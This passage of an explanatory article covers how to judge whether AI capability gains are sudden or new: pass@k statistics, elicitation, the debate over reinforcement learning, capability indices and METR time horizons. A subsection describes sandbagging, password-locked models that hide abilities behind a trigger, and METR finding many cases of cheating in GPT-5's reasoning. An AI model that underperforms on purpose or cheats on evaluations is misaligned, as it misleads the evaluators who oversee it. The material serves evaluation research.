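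Still, the result complicates comparisons between versions. Suppose that 30% of training runs with the old recipe would learn some skill, and 60% of runs with the new one. If a company trains each recipe once, there is a 42% chance (0.7 × 0.6) that the old version lacks the skill and the new one has it. This would look like a leap even though the new recipe only doubled the chance of learning the skill. There is also a 12% chance (0.3 × 0.4) that the skill disappears. Testing the two versions on more tasks wouldn't reveal this, because the randomness is in the training.

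An average over many runs can also mislead. In another experiment by Zhao and colleagues, small models learned to turn statements into questions. With one mixture of training sentences, some models scored 0% on new sentence types and others scored 80% to 100%, so an average of 50% would not describe any of them.

### Measuring very rare success

A score of zero may only mean that the tester made too few attempts. If a model solves each problem in a set of 164 once in 10,000 attempts, it will score 0% about 98 times in 100 on a test with one attempt per problem. A successor that succeeds ten times as often will usually score 0% too. When a later version finally scores 10%, the ability will seem to have appeared suddenly.

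Hu and colleagues proposed a method called PassUntil to measure such small rates. The tester keeps sampling answers to a problem until *r* of them are correct, and notes the total number of attempts, *K*. The estimated success rate is

*r* / *K*

If the second correct answer arrives on attempt 8,000, the estimate is 2/8,000, or 0.025%. Easy problems need only a few attempts, so most of the computing power goes to the hard ones. Hu and colleagues set *r*, the number of correct answers required, to 1 or 2 and gave up after about 100,000 attempts.

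With so few successes, the estimate for one problem is rough and tends to be too high, because a lucky early success raises it a lot. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the average estimate is about nine times that with *r* = 1 and twice that with *r* = 2. Statisticians usually correct this by using (*r* − 1)/(*K* − 1), which requires at least two successes. With no successes, the earlier calculation for a run of failures still gives an upper limit, but it takes about 30,000 failures to bring that limit below 1 in 10,000.

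Hu and colleagues trained models with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters and found that success rates as low as about 1 in 100,000 rose steadily with size. On several tasks the rate roughly followed

exp(−*cN*^(−*α*))

where *N* is the number of parameters and *c* and *α* are positive constants fitted to the data. From the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, they predicted that the largest would solve 5.987% of HumanEval's programming problems per attempt. The actual figure was 5.990%. This was the best of four such predictions. The worst, on a test that asks for the film described by a row of emoji, was about 19% too high. That is still useful for a task on which the real success rate was only 0.26%.

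On five of eight tasks in which the models had to pick up an unusual pattern from examples, the success rate grew faster than the formula allows, which Hu and colleagues call accelerated emergence. They proved that a chain of reasoning steps, each following the formula, would produce the opposite pattern, because the hardest step would eventually hold back the rest. They suggest instead that a model may contain several mechanisms for one task, and that a faster-improving mechanism takes over as models grow. They tested this only by checking that a curve based on the idea fits the data. On the remaining three tasks, the smallest models sometimes had no successes even in 100,000 attempts, so nobody knows the shape of those curves at the smallest model sizes.

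PassUntil needs an automatic way to check answers, and it doesn't work on multiple-choice tests because random guessing soon produces a correct answer. It is also expensive to use with agents. At a dollar per attempt, 30,000 failures on one task would cost $30,000.

### How to check an apparent jump

A tester who finds a jump can first rescore her saved answers with a graded measure, such as the number of wrong digits in arithmetic or the number of stages completed in a long agent task. If only one answer is acceptable and the service returns probabilities, she can use the probability of that answer. She should report this score beside the pass-or-fail score, since neither can replace the other.

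Comparing the pass rate with the share of correct steps can show whether the scoring explains a jump. Suppose each task has 30 steps, all of which must be correct to pass, and the pass rate rises from 4% to 74%. If the share of correct steps, *p*, rose from 90% to 99%, the formula *p*³⁰ predicts this rise, and the scoring explains why it is so sharp. If *p* rose only to 93%, the formula predicts a pass rate of 11%. A score of 74% would then mean that the new version gets most tasks completely right and makes many mistakes on the others. It may have learned to handle one kind of task but not another. An average would hide this, so the evaluator should look at the results task by task.

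If the old version scored zero, she should sample it many more times before saying that it never succeeds. It is sensible to do this on a few representative tasks first, because of the cost. (A rare success also raises the question of whether better prompting would make it common, which is a separate problem.)

The developer can then test the checkpoints it saved between the two versions, or during the training of the new one. Baherwani and colleagues tested the middle checkpoint, then the middle one of whichever half contained the change, and so on. This finds the turning point among 154 checkpoints in about eight tests, but only if models don't lose a task once they have learned it. That was true of their models, but a developer should check a few later checkpoints to make sure. If the change lies between two neighbouring checkpoints, only more frequent checkpoints could show whether it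 took less time than the interval between them.

Finally, the developer can repeat the training with different seeds. This usually isn't feasible for a large model, but the developer can train several small models with the old and new recipes, or reset the last layers of a larger one, as Zhao and colleagues did. If five small models all learned the skill with the new recipe and none did with the old one, that would be fairly good evidence that the recipe made the difference, though it wouldn't prove that the full-sized models behave the same way.

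### What two released versions leave open

An outsider normally has only the two released versions, so she can't find out whether the ability arrived abruptly. Two measurements are compatible with a straight line, a gentle curve or a vertical step. A better metric, such as a graded score instead of pass-or-fail, doesn't solve this because it still gives her only two measurements. If the share of correct steps went from 90% to 99%, she can't tell whether it rose gradually or suddenly between the versions.

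An evaluator who calls a change abrupt also has to specify what it is abrupt relative to. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, treats emergence as a statement about a particular sequence of models and measured quantity. An ability may appear abruptly, within 1,000 steps of a single training run, while the share of runs that learn it rises gradually as models get larger. Two commercial versions often differ in size, data and length of training at once, so it isn't clear which sequence they belong to.

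Comparing two versions of a model can't show when during training a gain appeared. It also can't show how much of the gain was luck, since each version is only one of the models its training recipe could have produced. The developer can investigate the timing by testing saved checkpoints and estimate the role of luck by doing more training runs. A tester without access to either can report that the new version is much better at the task, but has no grounds for calling the change sudden.

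## Whether the ability is new or was there already

Suppose a new version of a model writes working programs for 70 of 100 tasks, and the old version does so for 10 under identical conditions. The gap is too large to be luck, and the tester has checked that the metric doesn't make a small improvement look large. The old version may have lacked the ability, or it may have had it without showing it, for example because it writes good programs only when told to plan first.

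To claim that the old version could not do the tasks, the tester has to put at least as much effort into eliciting its best performance as she puts into the new one. She should also compare the best results from each version. Suppose a better prompt raises the old version from 10 tasks to 65, and the same effort raises the new version from 70 to 90. The new version then leads by 25 tasks. Comparing the old version's 65 with the new version's original 70 would show a lead of only 5, making it look as though almost nothing is new.

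### Prompts, tools and budgets

The easiest method is to rewrite the old version's prompt, for example by adding clearer instructions or a few worked examples. If the old version then succeeds, it already had the ability, unless the prompt supplied it. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) counts only "reasonable" prompts. For translating French words, asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting in a French-English dictionary is not. Worked examples can fall in between, because they may teach the method the task requires. To guard against this, a tester can take the examples from a different kind of problem.

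If the old version still fails after better prompting, that is weak evidence that it lacks the ability, because testers can try only a tiny share of the possible prompts. The evidence is a little stronger if they tried the prompt that works best for the new version, as well as prompts written by people who know the old version well.

Tools can also bring out an ability, but then the tester has to say exactly what she is claiming. With a calculator, an old version may be able to do a company's accounts even if it can't multiply on its own. Allowing more time or tokens is less likely to change what the test measures. If the old version still fails with ten times as many tokens, and usually stops well before the limit, it probably wasn't short of tokens.

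### Many attempts

If the old version solves a task in a fraction *p* of its attempts, the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

For a single task, pass@k is the probability that a model succeeds at least once in k attempts. If the model has a 1% chance of succeeding on each attempt, it has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256. A tester who allowed only one attempt would almost always conclude that the model couldn't do the task.

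In practice she has to estimate the success rate. If she sees one success in 100 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03% to 5.4%, so pass@256 could be anywhere from 6% to nearly 100%. To measure it properly she needs at least 256 attempts. Researchers usually make *n* attempts, count the *c* correct ones, and calculate

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts that contain no correct answer. With 10 attempts, 2 of them correct, there are 252 possible groups of five, and 56 contain no correct answer, so pass@5 is about 78%. Putting the observed rate of 20% into the simpler formula would give 67%. That method underestimates pass@k on average.

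A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems, and it can rise at small *k* while falling at large *k*. Suppose the old version solves one problem 50% of the time and another 2% of the time, while the new version solves the first 99% of the time and never solves the second. Pass@1 rises from 26% to about 50%, but pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* uses this kind of polarisation to explain why training can improve a model's first answers but reduce the number of problems it can solve overall.

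With enough attempts, a model may also guess the answer. On the AIME, an American mathematics competition, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Random guessing would solve about 23% of the problems with 256 attempts at each, and 64% with 1,024. The tester therefore has to check the reasoning behind rare correct answers, or use tasks where guessing is very unlikely to succeed, such as writing programs that must pass many hidden tests.

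Whether a rare ability is useful depends on whether someone can recognise the correct answer. An attacker who can try 256 ways into a computer system and see which one works doesn't need a reliable model. A doctor who received 256 different diagnoses, one of them correct, would be no better off. A new version that raised the success rate from 1% to 90% would help the doctor greatly, even though the ability wouldn't be new. Reporting pass@1 together with pass@k shows both how often the model succeeds on a single attempt and how often it succeeds at least once in k attempts.

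### A little extra training

Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that prompting misses. But if the old version improves after fine-tuning, it may have learned the ability from the examples, and a tester who keeps training it will eventually have made a new version of her own. She can use three controls to tell teaching from revealing:

- She can use very few examples. Four solved programming problems are unlikely to teach a model to program, but they can show it what sort of answer to give.
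- She can train on one kind of task and test on another. If examples about sorting lists also improve the programs that process dates, the training has probably brought out something the model already had.
- She can give the same training to a weaker model that is known to lack the ability. If the old version goes from 5% to 60% and the weaker model from 2% to 4%, the examples alone don't explain the gain. The control isn't perfect, because a stronger model may also learn faster.

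To test how well fine-tuning reveals abilities, Greenblatt and colleagues needed models they knew had a particular ability. They trained "password-locked" models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. In the programming experiment, for example, a locked model with 7 billion parameters imitated one with 1 billion. The researchers then tried to recover the ability without using the password.

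On tasks with long answers, a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. The multiple-choice exam MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer contains little information. Examples from one set of problems also unlocked performance on others, and sometimes unlocked abilities that the researchers had locked with a different password. On a task about explaining mistakes in code, however, fine-tuning on the reference explanations never raised the model's performance to the level it reached with the password.

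The quality of the examples mattered too. Locked models trained on examples from a weaker model, Llama 7B, became better than Llama 7B but did not reach their own hidden level. Without good examples, reinforcement learning still often recovered most of the ability, provided that someone could recognise good answers and the examples used as a starting point were not too poor.

These results suggest that failure after fine-tuning on good examples is much stronger evidence of inability than failure after prompting. But they come from small models of 2024 or earlier, and the researchers had hidden the abilities artificially. Abilities that a model fails to show for other reasons may be harder to recover. Fine-tuning may also be unreliable when a model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people who write the examples, the case that matters most for dangerous abilities.

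### The dispute over reinforcement learning

Developers now improve their models' mathematics and programming largely through reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each problem, a program checks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Because the model learns from its own answers, researchers disagree about whether this training adds abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable.

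Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared open models before and after reinforcement learning, giving them up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models were better on the first attempt, but the starting models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then usually overtook them. The table shows one training run of Qwen2.5 7B, tested on 821 mathematics problems it had not seen in training.

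| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the 30 AIME problems from 2024, the same starting model solved 23 at least once. A version another team trained from it solved 19, all among those 23. Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained models' reasoning abilities come from the starting models and can't exceed theirs. By contrast, a model trained on solutions written by the stronger DeepSeek-R1 beat its starting model at every number of attempts.

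Guessing doesn't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the working behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, the starting model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. In a much smaller check on AIME, the starting model had one for five of six problems, and the trained model for four of six. The programming tests, where guessing rarely works, showed the same pattern.

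Part of the gain in first attempts may come from learning to answer properly rather than from better mathematics. Yue and colleagues gave the starting models no worked examples, so these models often wrote badly formatted or nonsensical answers. Training would have raised their scores by correcting this.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why this training might have trouble adding abilities. In GRPO, a widely used method, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and each attempt gets a score of

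(*r* − average *r*) / standard deviation of *r*

where *r* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two of eight attempts succeed, the successes score about +1.7 and the failures about −0.6, and training makes the successful answers more likely. If all eight fail, every attempt scores zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A problem that the model solves once in 1,000 attempts would produce a success in fewer than 1% of such groups.

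Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, object that tests like those of Yue and colleagues leave little room to detect new abilities. On the MATH500 benchmark, the Qwen starting model already solved 96.2% of the problems within 256 attempts, leaving only 19 of the 500 unsolved. Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change the result. *ProRL* (2025) argues that it does. According to Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, that paper presents evidence that prolonged training can enable a model to solve problems that the starting model failed even with extensive sampling.

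Yuan and colleagues looked for new abilities using a task that no model could have encountered before. They taught 25 string-altering functions, with meaningless names such as func_16, to Llama 3.1 8B. Then they used reinforcement learning to train it on pairs, in which the output of one function becomes the input of the other. They tested it on functions that they had left out of this second stage. Accuracy on chains of three functions rose from about 5% to 30%, and on chains of four from 1% to 15%, although the second stage had included only pairs.

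Reinforcement learning on single functions instead brought the model to about 90% on those, but it stayed below 25% on pairs and near zero on longer chains. If a chain needed only reliable steps, 90% accuracy per step should have given about 81% on pairs and 73% on chains of three. The model must have lacked something besides the steps, and training on pairs seems to have supplied it. Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers to the pairs did not supply it, since accuracy on chains of three never passed 2.6%. This is the best evidence against the view that reinforcement learning adds nothing, though Abdulsalam and colleagues point out that Llama may have learned general patterns for combining operations before the experiment began.

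*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* gives a simpler explanation for some gains, which is that models become more reliable at each step. Success rates multiply across steps, so raising the rate on each of five steps from 30% to 70% raises the overall rate from 0.24% to about 17%. In the paper's experiments, models trained only on single operations in invented systems of algebra were tested on problems with two to five operations. They reliably solved 22.6% of the problems that the starting models had failed in all 128 attempts, which the paper counts as new capability. But 128 attempts are too few to establish that an ability is absent. A model with a 0.24% success rate has about a 73% chance of failing all 128, but about a 91% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000.

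Abdulsalam and colleagues allowed more attempts and could check every step. They trained a small model from scratch to shorten strings by fixed rules, such as replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model only for reaching the right final symbol. Solving these problems one rule at a time often took more than the 256 tokens allowed. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of the 32 problems on the two hardest of five levels in 1,024 attempts each. Afterward, it solved problems at those levels within 16 attempts by combining rules into valid shortcuts, such as replacing "bae" directly with "a".

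They got a similar result when they trained the much larger Qwen3 4B to simplify logic circuits. At the four levels where the step-by-step solution didn't fit the budget, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 problems within 16 attempts. The starting model rarely solved any, even with 1,024 attempts. The trained model also used a kind of shortcut that nobody had demonstrated or required, and applied it correctly to seven of nine circuits.

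However, the token limit made these problems hard. The starting model solved 39 of the 40 circuits that fit within the limit, so it might have solved many of the others the long way with more tokens. If so, solving them was not a new ability, though solving them in so few steps may have been. A tester who compares two versions under a tight token limit could also mistake solving problems in fewer steps for a new ability to solve them at all.

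Other results suggest that reinforcement learning often fails to add abilities. *OMEGA* (2025) reports strong gains on the mathematical skills that models practised, but accuracy near zero in most settings that called for a new strategy. *Composition-RL* (2026) found that an 8-billion-parameter model reached 74% accuracy on chains of three linked problems after practising on pairs, compared with 46% after ordinary reinforcement learning. The gain is large, but average accuracy would also rise if the model had merely become more reliable.

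Experiments by Cai and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning can extend what a model is able to solve when it is combined with a little outside help. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by 0.5 points on average. They then tried a different procedure for three rounds, each time picking 20 problems at or just beyond the edge of what the model could solve in 256 attempts, fine-tuning it on a teacher's solutions to them, and applying reinforcement learning. This raised pass@256 by 9.8 points. The result also shows the limits of using few examples as a control, because a small number of well-chosen solutions, followed by a lot of practice, may teach a model something new.

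By 2026 the two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Ordinary reinforcement learning on familiar mathematics seems mostly to make existing solutions more reliable. But if the model already has the component skills, the reward requires it to combine them, and some attempts succeed, reinforcement learning can produce solutions that the starting model practically never finds. Whether to call this a new ability depends partly on how many attempts and tokens the starting model gets. All of these experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they are only a rough guide to what much longer training does to the largest commercial models.

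When a tester compares two commercial versions, both have usually had this kind of training. As the table shows, the training can reduce the number of problems a model solves when given many attempts. The old version may therefore fail all 256 attempts at a problem that its starting model would have solved, and outsiders can rarely test the starting model. Light fine-tuning, if the developer allows it, might restore the old version's ability to solve the problem.

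### Deliberate underperformance

Elicitation assumes that the model's output is aimed at the task. A model might instead perform below its ability because it treats the situation as a test, which researchers call sandbagging. If only the old version did this, the new one would appear to have gained an ability, while sandbagging by the new version could hide a real gain.

When METR evaluated GPT-5 before its release in 2025, it looked for evidence on this point beyond the scores. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes an "assurance checklist" of questions for OpenAI, whose answers made METR more confident that the measured capabilities weren't misleading. METR also had an AI system review GPT-5's written reasoning, and judged that the model was unlikely to be strategically underperforming. This review found many cases of cheating, so it could detect at least some kinds of misconduct.

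Both forms of assurance have limits. A checklist is reliable only if the developer answers honestly and knows its own model well. A review of the reasoning works only if the reasoning reflects what the model is doing. METR has some evidence that it does in harder cases. In an experiment that gave models clues to questions they couldn't otherwise answer, models that needed written reasoning to use a clue almost always wrote enough for an automated monitor to detect its use. METR expects that extending its approach to more capable models will take considerable work.

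### What success and failure prove

One success is enough to prove that the old version has an ability, provided that it didn't guess, remember the answer or get it from the prompt. However many times it fails, a better prompt or a longer search might still have worked, so the failures are evidence only about what it can do with the amount of help it received.

Anyone who claims that an ability is new should therefore describe how they looked for it in the old version. "The old version can't do this" is less informative than "the old version solved none of these 50 tasks in 1,000 attempts each, with the best of 12 prompts, or after fine-tuning on 20 examples". Readers can then judge whether the search was thorough, and anyone with access to the old version can extend it. A later success by the old version would show that the claim was wrong.

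The tester can also check whether her search would have found the ability if it had been there. If she can fine-tune the old version, she can password-lock a copy, so that it shows some other skill only when the prompt contains a password. She then asks a colleague who doesn't know the password to bring out that skill with the same prompts, number of attempts and examples she used in her search. If he fails, her search wasn't good enough to support a claim of inability. If he succeeds, the claim becomes more credible, although the ability in question may still be harder to bring out than the one she hid.

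## Measuring a change of pace across many versions

An ability can be new without being surprising, because developers improve their models all the time. To tell whether a gain is unusually large, a tester has to compare it with the trend across many earlier versions, since two versions alone don't show how large a gain to expect.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

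| Version | Release date in 2026 | Index score | Gain over the previous version | Gain expected at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | February 5 | 154.98 | | |
| Opus 4.7 | April 16 | 155.93 | 0.95 | 2.7 |
| Opus 4.8 | May 28 | 157.73 | 1.80 | 1.6 |
| Opus 5 | July 24 | 161.59 | 3.86 | 2.2 |

Over the whole period the gain was 6.6 points, close to the 6.5 that the trend predicted. Comparing only two versions can mislead, since progress seems to speed up to about 25 points a year between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 and to slow to 5 between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Much of this unevenness may be error in the scores, since the 90% interval for Opus 5 alone runs from 158.9 to 164.7.

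### One scale for many benchmarks

It's hard to follow a trend for years on a single benchmark, because the early models score close to zero and the later ones close to 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, present the method behind Epoch's index, which places models and benchmarks on a common scale. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is

σ(*α*(*C* − *D*))

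where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is a slope that sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. If capability equals difficulty, the score is 50%.

For example, the paper gives GPT-4o a capability of 1.77 and GPT-5 a capability of 2.65. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, GPT-4o should score about 33% and GPT-5 about 88%.

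Nobody knows these numbers beforehand, so a computer estimates them all together. It starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. A small penalty discourages extreme values. The scale has no natural zero, because adding 1 to every capability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore fix the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, at 0 and its slope at 1.

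The method can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests. Suppose model A scores 88% on an easy benchmark and model C scores 50% on a hard one. Model B scores 98% on the easy one and 12% on the hard one. If both slopes are 1 and the easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0, A's capability is about 2.0 and B's is about 3.9. B's 12% then implies that the hard benchmark has a difficulty of about 5.9. Because C scored 50% on it, C's capability is also about 5.9, which is about 3.9 units above A's.

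This result depends heavily on B's score on the easy benchmark, which is nearly saturated (so close to the maximum that it hardly distinguishes strong models). If B had scored 97%, the gap between A and C would be 3.5 units, and if B had scored 99%, it would be 4.6. A couple of badly worded questions could change B's score by that much. Changing C's score from 49% to 51% would move C by only 0.08 units.

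More connections make the estimates steadier, but the data are sparse. Even after leaving out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer, Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Many of the scores came from outside sources that had tested different models with different harnesses. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how hard the newest benchmarks are, because few models do well on them yet.

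The index also treats capability as a single number, which Ho and colleagues admit is false. Claude models did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. An index is therefore useful for measuring the general pace of progress, but it is a poor way to find a particular new ability. A new version could become much better at designing viruses while its score barely changed on an index made up mostly of mathematics and programming.

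### When the scores change afterwards

Each time Epoch AI adds results, it re-estimates the whole index, so a model's score can change long after its release. In an edition with models up to December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro was 2 points ahead of GPT-5.2. In the later edition, which includes models from the summer of 2026, GPT-5.2 is slightly ahead. Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 140.5 to 143.0 between the two editions, which is more than two months of progress at 14 points a year.

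A tester should therefore take all her scores from one edition. If she took the old version's score from the early edition and the new version's from the later one, she could mistake a revised estimate for a gain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 keep the same scores across editions only because Epoch fixes them at 130 and 150 to define the index's scale.

### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is easier to interpret than index points, because it measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can do. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR combined three sets of tasks, with tasks ranging from software chores that take a person a few seconds up to research problems that can take an expert eight hours. METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, runs the model on it, and fits a curve showing how the success rate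 falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported. The large gap between the two horizons means that the success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. On a logistic curve through those two points, the model would still complete about 30% of 20-hour tasks.

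A slowly falling curve makes the horizon hard to measure precisely. If the model's true success rate on tasks of nearly five hours were 55% instead of 50%, the horizon would be about 6 hours 47 minutes, or 40% longer. The upper end of METR's interval for Opus 4.5 was more than 20 hours, which METR attributed mostly to a shortage of data.

In January 2026 METR replaced its task suite with Time Horizon 1.1, which has more long tasks and leaves out some flawed tasks. The measured time horizon of Opus 4.5 rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes, and that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max rose from about 2 hours 53 minutes to 3 hours 57 minutes. The horizon of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 9 minutes to 4. Lower estimates for old models and higher ones for recent models make the trend steeper, even though the models themselves haven't changed.

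*METR Time Horizons* estimates that time horizons now grow about tenfold a year, compared with roughly threefold before 2024. Some of that acceleration is real, since newer models had also extended the series. But comparing the old suite's trend with the new suite's would have exaggerated it.

METR revised the figures again in March 2026, when a correction to its calculation lowered recent estimates by up to a fifth. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 14 hours 30 minutes in February to 11 hours 59 minutes.

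METR doesn't consider its estimates above about 16 hours reliable, because the suite has too few tasks that long. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, passed this limit. The disputed estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol show how little can be measured reliably with the suite at this level.

An index can partly fill the gap. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale predicts the logarithm of the horizon fairly well (R² = 0.85), with each extra unit multiplying the horizon by about 40. At the rate of progress they measured, 0.55 units a year, the horizon would double about every four months. But the relationship comes from models within the suite's range and may not hold beyond it. AB Statistical Consulting's *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* used Anthropic's own index scores to estimate a horizon of about 34 hours for Mythos Preview, while Forecasting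 AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* used them to estimate 87 hours.

### Finding a bend in the line

A tester with a series of scores on one scale can fit a straight line to the earlier versions' scores and extend it to the new version's release date. The residual is the distance between the new score and the line. Dividing it by the slope converts it to a length of time, which is more intuitive. On an index that rises 14 points a year, a version 5 points above the line is about four months ahead of the trend.

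She then has to compare the residual with the usual scatter. If earlier versions typically lay 1.5 points from the line, a new version 1 point above it is ordinary, but one 5 points above it is unusual. This comparison slightly overstates how unusual the new version is, because the line itself is uncertain and gets more so the further she extends it.

One high score doesn't show that the pace has changed. The score may be a fluke, or the developer may have been behind its competitors and caught up. The developer may also have trained an unusually large model, which brings forward gains that would otherwise have come later. The tester needs several versions after the change to tell whether it lasts. She can then fit two lines to the scores, meeting at a breakpoint, and compare their slopes.

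Two lines almost always fit better than one, because they have more freedom to follow the noise. An information criterion charges for that freedom. A common one, the Bayesian information criterion or BIC, is

*n* ln(*S*/*n*) + *k* ln(*n*)

where *n* is the number of versions, *S* is the sum of the squared residuals, and *k* is the number of values the analyst fitted. The lower total wins. A straight line has two fitted values, its height and its slope. A line with one bend has four, because the analyst also fits a second slope and the date of the bend.

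Suppose there are 14 versions, and *S* is 28 for the straight line and 14 for the bent one. The BIC is 15.0 for the straight line and 10.6 for the bent one, so the bent line is the better choice. If the bent line had only reduced *S* to 21, its BIC would have been 16.2, and the straight line would have been the better choice. With so few versions, the bend has to reduce the squared error by almost a third to give a lower BIC.

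Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses the BIC to choose between a straight line and a line with one bend, then compares the chosen model with seven other curves, including an exponential and a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. A curve that bends upward can fit past data well and still predict badly. Epoch therefore fitted each curve to only the early data, measured its error over the following six months, added one more data point, and repeated this to the end of the series.

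Epoch did this for four measures of capability. On three of them (its own index, METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics index), progress had clearly sped up. Two separate lines described the data best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. But several smooth curves predicted almost as well, so Epoch couldn't say exactly how fast progress had become or whether it was still speeding up.

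A single straight line predicted best on the fourth measure, which is based on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML V2. In this test, models get only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers haven't trained them for such conditions. The series also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a bend in the trend could easily be missed. The other three measures consist mostly of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. Progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up as much.

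Epoch also checked whether the choice of models affected the result. Developers now release models more often, and that alone can look like faster progress under some ways of arranging the data. The conclusion held whether Epoch used only record-breaking models, only the main numbered releases, or daily values interpolated between releases.

The date of the change is less certain. In one analysis, Epoch estimated that its index accelerated by 90% in April 2024 and METR's horizon by 40% in October 2024. In another, Epoch split the index at September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, and found that scores rose 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the rest. An analyst who tries every possible date and keeps the one that gives the largest change will overstate it.

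### Anthropic's faster year

The most detailed attempt so far to measure a change of pace covers only Anthropic's models. The company keeps its own version of Epoch's index, called the AECI, which includes internal models as well as released ones. Mythos Preview stood out on this index in April 2026. Forecasting AI Futures calculated that it represented more than eight months of progress, only two months after Opus 4.6.

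From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR examined Anthropic's data to find out whether its progress had sped up and how much of the change was due to AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main result, which is that Anthropic's scores had risen since October 2025 at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

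METR is less certain than the interval suggests. It thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but says it would not be surprised if the true multiple were close to 1.3 or 3. This is partly because the index consists of well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can mark, and the models may have improved less at messier work.

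The baseline is also uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If Anthropic's normal rate were 20% higher than the rate METR measured for those years, the acceleration would be about 1.6 times instead of 1.9.

The public scores in Epoch's later edition allow a rough check. From Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic gained 20.4 points, or about 13 a year. From Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it gained 15.6 points, or about 22 a year, which is 1.7 times as fast. If the calculation ends instead with Opus 5, which came out six weeks later and scored slightly lower, the ratio drops to 1.4. The public data suggest that Anthropic sped up, but they can't show by how much, because the estimate depends heavily on which model comes last.

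METR had access to far more evidence. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that METR saw scores for unreleased models, figures on training methods and computing power, and internal surveys and documents, and that it interviewed about 15 staff members. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. In exchange for the access, Anthropic could remove any information that wasn't already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of it.

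METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had made the cuts and whether its findings depended on them. This is better than silent editing, but outsiders still cannot redo the analysis. The 1.9 is easier to assess than the rest because it comes from a published kind of calculation, and the public scores point the same way.

### A step or a steeper slope

A jump like Mythos Preview's could mean either that Anthropic made a single advance and then carried on at its old pace, or that it started to improve its models faster.

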